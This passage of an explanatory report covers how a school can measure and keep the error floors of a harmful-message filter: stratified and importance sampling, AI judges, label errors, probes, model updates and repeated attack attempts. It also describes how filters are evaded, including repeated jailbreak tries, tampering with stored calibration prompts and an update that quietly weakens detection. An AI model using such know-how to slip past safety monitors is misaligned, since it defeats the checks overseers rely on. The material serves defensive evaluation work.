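At a threshold of 0.50, the school's filter misses 10% of harmful messages. To lower that to 5%, it would have to refer at least 5.3% of harmful messages, or 53 a day, even if it could identify its own misses perfectly. The band from 0.30 to 0.50 contains 60 harmful messages, close to that minimum, but also 1,980 harmless ones that the filter can't distinguish from the harmful ones.

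The size of the band can also differ between groups of users. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, trained a hate-speech classifier on English and chose the two thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while missing at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of other posts. They then used the same thresholds to test the classifier on 3,017 posts in English, in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil.

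| Language | Hateful posts allowed | Other posts wrongly flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil and English mixed | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The classifier met both error limits on the Tamil posts, but only because it sent almost two-thirds of them to a human reviewer. In a school, Tamil-speaking students would wait for review far more often than their classmates, and a report that listed only the two error rates would make the filter seem to serve them better.

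## Checking a floor when labels are scarce

Staff can read the flagged messages to find the harmful ones a filter caught, but the harmful ones it missed are mixed in with everything it passed. On an ordinary day, the school's filter passes 98,110 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Staff who read passed messages at random would find about one harmful message in every 981.

### Two rates with one name

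The harmful share of the passed messages is 100 / 98,110, or 0.10%. The missed-harm rate is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the harmful share of passed traffic, although the term usually means the missed-harm rate. A supplier who followed their usage could truthfully report a false negative rate of 0.1% for a filter that misses one harmful message in ten.

To get the missed-harm rate from the harmful share, the school also needs to know how many harmful messages the filter caught:

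missed-harm rate = rP / (rP + C)

Here r is the harmful share of passed messages, P is the number of passed messages, and C is the number of harmful messages caught. Staff can estimate C by labelling a sample of the flagged messages and multiplying the share that is harmful (the precision) by the total number of flagged messages. At the school, C is 47.6% of 1,890, or about 900, so the missed-harm rate is 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%.

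A low harmful share can therefore go with a high missed-harm rate. Wei and colleagues measured personal attacks on six Reddit forums. They made up about 3% of the visible comments on one forum, r/sex, and 4% on another, r/pcmasterrace. But moderators had removed up to 41% of the attacks on r/sex and only up to 18% on r/pcmasterrace. (These are upper limits because the calculation counts every removed comment as an attack.)

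The rarer the missed harms, the more labels it takes to estimate their share. To get within 20% of the true share with 95% probability, random sampling needs about 865 labels if the share is 10%, 9,500 if it is 1%, and 96,000 if it is 0.1%. The school would need about 94,000 labels, which would take 784 hours at 30 seconds each, and would learn only that the missed-harm rate is between about 8.2% and 11.8%. If the filter misses five self-harm messages a day, estimating their share with the same precision would take about 1.9 million labels.

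### Sampling more where harm is likely

Stratified sampling reduces the work by using a classifier's scores to sort the passed messages into bins. Staff label a random sample from each bin, then weight each bin's harmful share by the bin's size:

r = Σ (N_h / N) × r_h

N_h is the number of messages in bin h, N is the total number of passed messages, and r_h is the harmful share that staff found in the bin. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient, but the estimate is still unbiased because people decide every label.

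Staff should label more messages in bins that are large or contain both harmful and harmless messages. The most efficient number to label in each bin is proportional to N_h × √(r_h(1 − r_h)). The table applies this formula to the school, using the filter's own scores and the same target of 20%. Staff would draw the messages from a month of traffic, since one day doesn't contain enough high-scoring ones.

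| Score | Passed messages a day | Harmful among them | Labels with random sampling | Labels with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2,040 | 60 | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2,990 | 20 | 2,900 | 4,600 |
| Below 0.2 | 93,080 | 20 | 89,300 | 25,600 |
| Total | 98,110 | 100 | about 94,100 | about 36,600 |

The best split reduces the number of labels needed by about 60%. Most of the remaining labeling is in the lowest bin, which has 20 harmful messages among 93,080.

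The school doesn't know the harmful share of each bin in advance, so staff first label a small pilot sample from each one. A pilot of 50 messages from the lowest bin would almost certainly contain no harmful ones. If staff concluded that the whole bin was harmless, they would label nothing more there and overlook a fifth of the misses. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary harmful message and one imaginary harmless message to each pilot. But harm is so rare at the school that one imaginary harmful message in 52 makes the lowest bin look far more harmful than it is. About 93% of the remaining labels would then go there, almost the same as with random sampling. The school would need a pilot of thousands of messages to get most of the saving in labels.

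Wei and colleagues tested the method on comments that passed their ten-word filter, which caught only a third of the toxic ones. Of the comments that passed, 4.1% were toxic. They trained a separate classifier to sort these comments into bins and simulated labelling by revealing the dataset's existing labels. Random sampling needs about 2,250 labels to estimate the 4.1% to within 20%. The best stratified design saved up to half of those labels, while the worst did no better than random sampling. Bins with equal numbers of comments worked better than bins of equal score width, and using a pilot sample worked better than labelling every bin equally. Using too many bins wasted labels on pilot samples. On the Reddit forums, they calculated savings of 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the classifier on a different forum.

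The intervals in these calculations rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when staff find only a few harmful messages in a bin. They would find about five in the school's lowest bin, and each would count about 12 times as much as one from the top bin. A safer method is to calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound for each bin, with δ divided by the number of bins, and add the results. At the school, this would raise the upper limit on missed messages from 117 to about 145 a day, and the upper limit on the missed-harm rate from 11.5% to 14%.

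Importance sampling gives each message its own chance of selection instead of using bins. If p(x) is the chance of drawing message x in an ordinary random sample and q(x) is the chance that staff actually used, the message gets this weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A message that was ten times as likely as usual to be sampled counts as a tenth of a message. The catch rate is the total weight of the harmful messages that the filter flagged, divided by the total weight of all harmful messages in the sample. Suppose staff find 45 harmful messages that the filter flagged, each with a weight of 0.2, and 10 that it missed, each with a weight of 0.1. The correct estimate is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, while the unweighted catch rate would be 45/55, or 82%.

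*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) develops an adaptive version. Staff label a small batch, a model uses those labels to update its estimate of where harm is likely, and staff draw more of the next batch from there. The method works only if every message that could affect the result has some chance of selection. If staff never drew messages that score below 0.2, they would leave out 20 of the school's 100 daily misses and estimate a missed-harm rate of 8.2% instead of 10%.

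A very small chance of selection is also risky, because a message drawn at a hundredth of the usual rate has a weight of 100 and can change the whole estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing in some ordinary random draws so that the same labels can be reused later to measure something else. This also limits the weights. If a fifth of the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 5.

They compared methods on seven datasets by estimating F1 with 2,000 labels, and their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on six. On one dataset, with about one positive example per 1,075 negative ones, random and stratified sampling had mean squared errors at least ten times as large as their method's. But the stratified method in that comparison sampled each bin in proportion to its size, so the result doesn't show that importance sampling beats the unequal split described above. The datasets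 covered problems such as product matching and card fraud, not AI safety. The method's confidence intervals are approximate.

### Using an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that labels messages according to written instructions. It could read all of the school's passed messages in a day, but its mistakes would bias the result. If the judge labels a share s of harmful messages and a share t of harmless messages correctly, and r is the true harmful share, it will label this share as harmful:

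j = s × r + (1 − t)(1 − r)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. Among the school's 98,110 passed messages, it would correctly label 90 as harmful and wrongly label another 980. Counting all of these as misses would give 1,070 misses a day and a missed-harm rate of 54%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, first published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test, solves the equation for r:

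r = (j + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This gives the right answer, 100 misses, if the school knows the judge's error rates exactly. The table shows the answers it gives if the school believes the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless messages but the true figure is slightly different.

| Harmless messages the judge really mislabels | Messages it labels harmful | Corrected estimate of misses |
|---|---|---|
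| 0.9% | 972 | −10, treated as 0 |
| 1.0% | 1,070 | 100 |
| 1.1% | 1,168 | 210 |

People would have to label about 38,000 harmless messages to measure a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points, so the correction saves little work at this base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It recommends a small pilot to find out whether harmful or harmless examples contribute more to that uncertainty, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more. For rare harms, this will usually mean labelling more harmless examples.

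*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the formula divides by s + t − 1, which is close to zero when the judge does little better than guessing. Even a judge that caught all 30 harmful examples in a test might miss almost 10% of harmful examples in general. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its calculations instead of treating a measured 100% as certain.

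Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge in a different way. The judge labels everything, people label a random sample of the same messages, and the difference between the two on that sample serves as the correction:

r = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in sample)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. A version called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the school messages that the filter passed, the best λ is only about 0.08, and using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 7%, because 980 of the judge's 1,070 flags are false. If the same judge read the messages that the filter flagged, about half of which are harmful, it could reduce the number of labels needed to estimate precision by about 80%. The 80% figure assumes that the judge makes no more mistakes on flagged messages than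 on others. It probably does make more, because harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags are likely to be hard for the judge to classify too.

The two corrections make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labelled sample from the traffic being measured, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the sample has a different mix of harmful and harmless messages from that traffic. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the mix to differ but requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a judge with measured error rates. The test limits the chance of wrongly passing a model, but it is more powerful than a test using human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough.

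Letting the judge reason before it answers may not help. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a safety classifier limited to 1% false positives caught 40.0% of harmful items when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved overall accuracy.

The school can get more from a judge by using it to find possible misses and having people check them. Staff could read all 1,070 messages that the judge labelled harmful, which would take about nine hours, and find 90 of the 100 misses. They could then label 3,000 random messages from the other 97,040. If none were harmful, the school could be 95% confident that the judge had overlooked no more than 97 misses. Adding the 90 already found gives at most 187 misses, so the missed-harm rate for that day would be at most 187 / (187 + 900), or about 17%. This bound is too loose to prove a 95% floor, but it needs only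 4,070 labels and is valid however bad the judge is.

### When the judge and the filter miss the same messages

Both corrections can fail if the school measures the judge's error rates on the wrong messages. Suppose the judge never flags harmless messages and catches 90% of harmful ones in general, but only 20% of those that get past the filter. It would flag 20 of the 100 misses. The Rogan-Gladen correction would divide 20 by 0.9 and estimate 22 misses, or a missed-harm rate of 2.4%. The filter would appear to meet a 95% floor even though it misses 10% of harmful messages.

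Shared blind spots like this occur in practice, as the overlapping misses in Karne's experiment showed. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and another classifier, Beaver, had not been trained on this rule. On one dataset, their detection rates were about 12 percentage points lower for violations of this rule than for violations of the rules they had been trained on. WildGuard, whose training covered the rule, caught 91%. A school that used Beaver to check Llama Guard would therefore miss many of these violations.

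To detect a shared blind spot, people have to label a random sample of messages that both the filter and the judge passed. They should repeat this for each new filter, since different filters miss different messages. Fiedler shows how reusing a judge's error rates can mislead. Two judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one AI model than for another. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

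No formula can help if the judge reports nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers found 23 defects. The judge wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of another 220 conversations, but the company had never connected its findings to the check that decided whether a conversation failed. Before relying on a judge, the school should therefore send it some clearly harmful messages and confirm that they appear in the final count.

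### Errors in the human labels

Labelling mistakes can also distort a threshold chosen with the umbrella algorithm. Suppose 10 of the 100 messages in the school's calibration set are homework questions wrongly labelled harmful. Most of them would score below 0.20. Because the algorithm allows only one miss among the 100, the threshold would fall to the second-lowest score in the set, and the filter would block a large share of harmless messages.

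*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies this effect. In one of its examples, 15% of the labels in each class are wrong. A threshold that appears to miss 5% of harmful items really misses about 0.6%, so the floor holds, but the threshold also blocks about 70% of harmless items, compared with 36% if the labels were right.

Their noise-adjusted version of the algorithm estimates how many of the apparent misses come from wrong labels. Let a be the share of messages labelled harmful that really are harmful, and b the share of messages labelled harmless that are really harmful. If the filter passes a share H of the messages labelled harmful and a share B of those labelled harmless, then:

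true missed-harm rate = H − (1 − a) / (a − b) × (B − H)

At a threshold of 0.30, the school's filter misses 4% of harmful messages and passes 97% of harmless ones. If 10% of the "harmful" labels and 0.1% of the "harmless" labels are wrong, the filter will seem to miss 13.3% of harmful messages. The formula subtracts 9.3 percentage points to recover the true 4%.

The method needs a and b, and the school doesn't know them. If staff thought that 15% of the "harmful" labels were wrong instead of 10%, the formula would give a missed-harm rate below zero, and the adjusted algorithm could choose a threshold that breaks the floor. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for figures that are sure to understate the errors. They found that even estimates that are right on average don't keep the missed-harm rate within its limit with high probability. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under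 label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that the error rates can't be determined from the labelled data alone, because different combinations of error rates and true score patterns can produce the same data. The paper's method estimates the error rates by assuming a particular mathematical relationship between the classes, and its guarantees are for large samples.

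Both methods also assume that labelling mistakes depend only on whether a message is harmful, not on how it is worded. This is doubtful for self-harm, because labellers are more likely to miss a hint than a blunt statement. Hints would then be missing from the calibration set, the threshold would be too high, and the filter could fall below the floor without anyone noticing. With only 100 calibration messages, the school would do better to have a second counsellor check every label, which would take about 50 minutes. The counsellor should also check some of the messages labelled harmless, especially indirect ones.

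### Borrowing from other categories

Partial pooling estimates the catch rate in a small category by combining its own results with those from other categories. A simple version is:

estimate = (caught + k × overall catch rate) / (tested + k)

The number k sets how much weight the overall rate gets, measured in examples. Statisticians usually estimate k from the data, and it is large when the categories have similar catch rates. The overall rate matters less as a category gets more examples of its own.

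This often improves the estimates. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, a 2024 study of many small groups, found that such estimates were consistently more precise than those based on each group's results alone, except for large groups, where the precision was about the same.

But partial pooling can hide a collapsed category. Suppose the overall catch rate is 90%, k is 40, and the filter catches none of ten self-harm messages. The pooled estimate of the self-harm catch rate is (0 + 36) / 50, or 72%. The ten messages alone show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 26%. A k of 40 is reasonable if catch rates usually differ from the average by about five percentage points, but a collapsed category differs by much more than that.

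Studies in other fields have measured this problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates test results for groups of American students, found that strong pooling increased the error for very small groups when they differed from the data they were pooled with. Some of these groups averaged only two students per state. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which a drug didn't work for one group of patients. With complete pooling, which gives every group the same estimate, the 95% interval contained the true effect for that group only 15% of the time, compared with 95% when groups were estimated separately.

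In the same simulations, separate estimates correctly identified the group with no benefit in 51% of trials, while one partial pooling method did so in 65%. The school could therefore use partial pooling to decide which category to label next, but it should test each category's floor using only messages from that category.

### Messages written for a test

Staff can write 59 self-harm messages in an afternoon instead of searching through about 118,000 real ones. If the filter catches all 59, the school has evidence that it catches messages written by staff, which may be blunter or more grammatical than students' messages. Messages generated by a language model may also differ from students' messages, and a filter trained on similar artificial text may catch more of them than it would of students' messages.

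The mix of messages in a test set can change the result as much as the filter does. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in one curated set and 54% of the attacks in another, at nearly the same false-block rate. In the earlier example of blunt and indirect messages, the school's filter would catch 82.5% of a test set with equal numbers of each, instead of 90%. The school could correct for this by weighting the results to match the real proportions of each type, but it would need a sample of real harmful messages to know those proportions. The correction would also work only if the messages written for the test were as hard to catch as real ones of the same type.

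Red-team examples, which testers write to get past the filter, are even less like ordinary traffic. The missed-harm rate on them will usually be higher than in normal use, but it may still underestimate the rate for a determined attacker who tries something the testers didn't think of.

Written messages can still prove that the filter fails. If it misses ten plainly worded requests for help from a student in danger, the school doesn't need to know how common that wording is before it fixes the problem. Written messages are also the only way to test for harms that haven't happened yet.

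### What formal guarantees prove

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof about every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested. *Beyond Red-Teaming* attempts such a proof for three toxicity classifiers that its researchers trained from the openly available language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The set of all harmful messages is very hard to define, so they used the numbers each classifier computes just before its final step. They recorded these numbers for 10,000 harmful examples and drew a box around the results. Because the final step is simple, they could calculate the exact lowest score anywhere in the box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

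Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes. A box can contain combinations of numbers that no real message would produce, so a failure doesn't always mean that a harmful message can get through. In this case, some of the 10,000 examples did get through, with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. Any box containing one of these examples had to fail, but an ordinary test on the same examples would also have revealed the misses.

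The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful examples and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. The table compares that share with the catch rate on 100 harmful test messages, at the threshold that best balanced the two errors.

| Classifier | Share of fitted distribution above threshold | Catch rate on test messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
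| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% |

GPT-2 has the highest calculated share but catches the fewest harmful messages, so the share is a poor guide to a classifier's catch rate. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless test messages. The proofs cover only the classifier's final step and the kinds of harm in the 10,000 examples. The researchers list self-harm among the categories that could receive no guarantee.

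### Predicting when a classifier is wrong

Regime-conditional verification estimates the chance that a classifier's verdict is wrong but, despite its name, doesn't prove anything about the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu trained small probes to make this estimate from the classifier's internal numbers, with one probe for each "regime", or possible verdict. One probe checks "safe" verdicts, where any error is a missed harm, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts, where any error is a false block. If the probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

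They tested three classifiers on two datasets:

| Classifier and dataset | Missed harms that the probes caught | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
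| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

In three of the six cases, the probes caught more harm and reduced false blocks. In the other three, some of the gain may have come from flagging more often.

The probes can also give a warning without new labels, because their average estimate across "safe" verdicts approximates the harmful share of passed traffic. This works only while the probes remain accurate for current traffic. In simulations with Llama Guard 3, the researchers gradually added a harm category that the probes had not seen in training. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no added harm. After an alarm, people or an AI judge label some recent messages and the system retrains the probes. In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, this restored performance in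 79, using at most 1,500 labels each. At the school, harmful messages make up only 1% of traffic in total, so a new kind of self-harm message might never trigger such an alarm.

These results depend on labels from an AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, which were treated as correct in both training and testing. The labels agreed well but not perfectly with human ones. The data were single exchanges in English, and the method needs access to the classifier's internal numbers, which most commercial services don't provide. When the probes were given only the classifier's score, the share of missed harms they caught fell by 9 to 49 percentage points, because the classifier had given many of these harms confident "safe" scores.

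This matters for stratified sampling too, because if a filter's misses have very low scores, bins based on those scores won't separate them from harmless messages. A school with access to the filter's internal numbers could instead use a probe to create the bins and have people label the samples. The estimate would then remain valid even if the probe were wrong.

### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how strong a case each can make that a filter meets its floor, starting with the strongest.

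| Method | Strongest claim it supports | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real traffic, exact bound | The filter meets the floor, at a stated confidence level | People label correctly |
| Stratified sample, exact bound for each bin | The same, with a looser bound | Staff sample every bin at random and label correctly |
| Stratified or importance sample, approximate interval | The filter probably meets the floor | Every message can be drawn, and the sample contains enough harmful ones |
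| Prediction-powered inference | The same, sometimes with fewer labels | People label a random sample of the same traffic |
| Noise-adjusted threshold | The threshold meets the floor despite wrong labels | Experts never overstate the label errors, which don't depend on wording |
| Rogan-Gladen correction with reused error rates | A rough estimate of the missed-harm rate | The judge makes mistakes equally often on the new messages |
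| Partial pooling | A rough estimate for a small category | The category resembles the others |
| Regime-conditional verification | A warning that the filter may be getting worse | The probes are accurate for current traffic |
| Written and red-team messages | The filter catches messages like these | The messages are realistic |
| Formal guarantee for the final step | The filter flags everything in a defined region | Real harmful messages fall in that region |

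A school that wants to find failures should start with written messages, near the bottom of the table, because a few messages can reveal a collapsed category in minutes.

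## Keeping the floors after release

A statistical guarantee covers future messages only if they resemble the calibration set and neither the filter nor the model it protects has changed. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate the guarantee. A school should expect all three, because new students arrive every year and a supplier may update the software overnight.

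### When the model changes

An update to the main model can change a filter's error rates even if the filter itself stays the same. Probes are particularly at risk because a new version of the model computes different internal numbers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a newer release without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, making 18 comparisons.

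Seven of the updates started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. In eight of the nine comparisons for these updates, the false-block rate at least doubled. The other nine updates were mostly between versions of chat models. The rate at least doubled in two of those, fell by more than half in one, and changed by smaller amounts in the other six. Prompt formats and datasets also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

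| Update | False-block rate, after ÷ before | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
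| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two averages.) The catch rate also rose, as it did in every comparison where false blocks doubled, so these updates threatened the pass-rate floor. In the second row, false blocks almost disappeared, but the catch rate fell by half. An operator who relied only on complaints would have thought this update was an improvement.

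The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. It depends only on the order of the scores, and an update can move all the scores without changing their order. Suppose an update raises every score in the school's filter by 0.2. A message that used to score 0.3 now scores 0.5, so the filter at its old threshold of 0.5 behaves as it used to at 0.3. It catches 96% of harmful messages and blocks 2,970 harmless ones a day instead of 990. If the update lowers every score by 0.2, the filter catches only 80% of harmful messages.

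An overall pass rate can also hide an increase in false alarms on safe prompts that sound alarming. After the Phi update, the probe flagged ordinary harmless prompts only 1.17 times as often as before, but it flagged the alarming-sounding safe prompts in XSTest 2.2 times as often. After every update, the school would need to separately check its harmless messages that resemble each harm.

Shire and Kim recommend rescoring stored harmless prompts after each update and counting how many the filter now flags, which needs no new labels. In a wider set of 156 comparisons across many model layers, this check detected 94% of the cases where the false-block rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the same cases. Choosing a new threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-block rate back to within 2% of its target.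 It didn't always restore the catch rate, which in one case was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update.

The school's threshold has to keep the catch rate at or above its floor, so staff should also rescore the stored harmful messages and rerun the umbrella algorithm. The old labels are still valid as long as the supplier hasn't trained on those messages and they still resemble what students write.

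The stored messages need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim hid ten carefully chosen harmful prompts among 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They also simulated an attacker who controlled the update itself and weakened detection of a single harm category. In three of five attempts on one category, neither the AUROC check nor an estimate of the false-block rate detected the loss. Testing with a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected it each time, but Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack.

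These experiments don't establish how often updates cause either failure in commercial products, because they used open models with at most 9 billion parameters and only one comparison showed a large drop in the catch rate. Updating the main model wouldn't change the verdicts of a separate classifier that reads only the student's text. But the new model may refuse fewer harmful requests, which would raise the whole system's missed-harm rate, and an output classifier would have to judge answers written in a different style.

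### When the traffic changes

A change in the base rate (how common harmful messages are) affects different floors than a change in the messages within a category.

| Change | Example | Catch-rate floor for the category | Pass-rate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm of the same kind | Self-harm messages double before exams | Still met | Still met |
| New wording for a harm | Students start to use new slang | May fail | Still met |
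| New harmless topics | Health classes begin a unit on eating disorders | Still met | May fail |

If self-harm messages double from 50 to 100 a day and the filter still misses 5% of them, it meets its floor but misses five a day instead of 2.5. Alerts also increase, so the school may need more counsellors even though no error rate has changed.

An overall catch-rate floor is less stable than a floor for one category, because the overall rate also depends on the mix of messages. Suppose the filter catches 30 of 50 self-harm messages and 870 of 950 others, for an overall catch rate of 90%. If self-harm messages rise to 200 and nothing else changes, the filter catches 120 of them and 990 of all 1,150 messages. The overall rate drops to 86%, although the rate in each category stays the same.

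A threshold that adjusts itself to traffic can fail when the base rate changes. Suppose the supplier keeps the school's flag rate constant at 1.89%, or 1,890 messages a day. If harmful messages rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, the filter can catch at most 38% of them, even if every flag is correct. Shire and Kim found a similar effect when they updated thresholds using unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, catch rates on one dataset fell from 37–42% before the update to 21–23% after it.

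The school can't tell from the flag rate alone what has changed. The rate would rise from 1.89% to 2.78% either if harmful messages doubled or if the false-block rate rose from 1% to 1.9%. But about 65% of flags would be correct in the first case and 32% in the second, so staff could distinguish the two by labelling 100 flagged messages, which takes less than an hour.

### When somebody keeps trying

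A floor limits the share of harmful messages that get through, but an attacker needs only one. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − 0.95^n

If a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who makes 40 tries has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. With a missed-harm rate of 1%, the chance is still 33%, and keeping it below 5% would require a missed-harm rate of about 0.13%.

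Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks, each in up to 100 variations, and counted an attack as successful if any variation got through. Two sets of instructions from ordinary optimisation methods, which set no limit on missed attacks, each let through about 80% of the attacks, one within 40 tries and the other within 100. Instructions that CRISP chose for a 10% limit let through at most 7%, even after 100 tries. Those instructions missed 2% of single attempts, so if tries were independent, about 87% of the attacks would have got through within 100 tries.

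This is encouraging, but the 7% is two attacks out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Also, only 58% of harmless documents passed under the instructions. Attackers who adapt to the filter's responses might succeed more often, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Robustness to attackers therefore needs its own requirement, such as a limit on the share of attacks that succeed within 100 tries. A filter could miss only 1% of ordinary harmful messages but have a weakness that can be exploited every time, and students would soon share how. A filter that blocks every known trick could still miss a subtle hint from a student in danger, who isn't trying to evade anything. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports coverage of harmful requests and robustness testing in separate sections.

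Making a safeguard more robust can also increase false blocks. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it first hid Fable 5's restriction on AI development. According to Anthropic, a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

The school can limit repeated attempts without changing the threshold. For example, it could suspend an account for review after three blocked requests for help bullying someone. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 14% chance of getting a request through before the suspension. This would be a bad rule for self-harm, because a student who writes again needs help.

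### The emergency change to Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to fix a weakness while the whole product was offline. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new cyber classifier.

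According to Anthropic, the reported technique had got past only the safety margin and had produced nothing uniquely dangerous. Less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack.

The new classifier wrongly blocked more routine coding and debugging requests, and Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Its scheme lists debugging as benign use, which the classifiers aren't supposed to block, so these were errors by the company's own definition. The success rate of over 99% that Anthropic reported applies to one technique, not to cyber misuse in general.

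Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The company had already announced a similar change for biology. Part of the drop in cyber interventions may come from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for flaws.

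### A monitoring routine

The school needs two audit samples of fixed size for each cell. The first is a stored set of labelled messages, such as 100 harmful ones per category and 1,000 harmless ones, which staff keep secret from the supplier. Staff can run this set through the system every night without further labelling, and if the results change, the software has changed, even if the supplier didn't announce an update. The second is a fresh random sample of real messages, which staff label each month. If results on this sample get worse while those on the stored set stay the same, the traffic has changed.

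Fresh samples work well for measuring false blocks but are slow to yield examples of rare harms. Labelling 500 random messages a day would take about four hours and find one self-harm message every four school days, or 45 a year. Stratified sampling helps, and counsellors can check for a collapse in detection by writing a few new test messages each month in the language students currently use.

Repeated testing creates another problem. If a filter misses exactly 5% of harmful messages and staff test it every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten months is about 40%. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score, E, which starts at 1 and changes with each labelled harmful message:

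after a miss: E becomes E × q / α

after a catch: E becomes E × (1 − q) / (1 − α)

Here α is the missed-harm limit and q is a higher rate that the school wants to detect. With α at 5% and q at 10%, each miss doubles E and each catch lowers it by about 5%. Staff raise an alarm when E reaches 20. If the true missed-harm rate is within the limit, the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how often staff check E. A filter that has stopped catching a category triggers the alarm after five messages, one that misses 20% after roughly 35, and one that misses 10% after roughly 160.

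To show that the filter still meets its floor, the school can run the same test with q below α. With q at 1%, E reaches 20 after 73 catches in a row. An ordinary test needs only 59, so being able to check at any time requires 14 more labels. Each miss adds about 39 to the number of catches needed.

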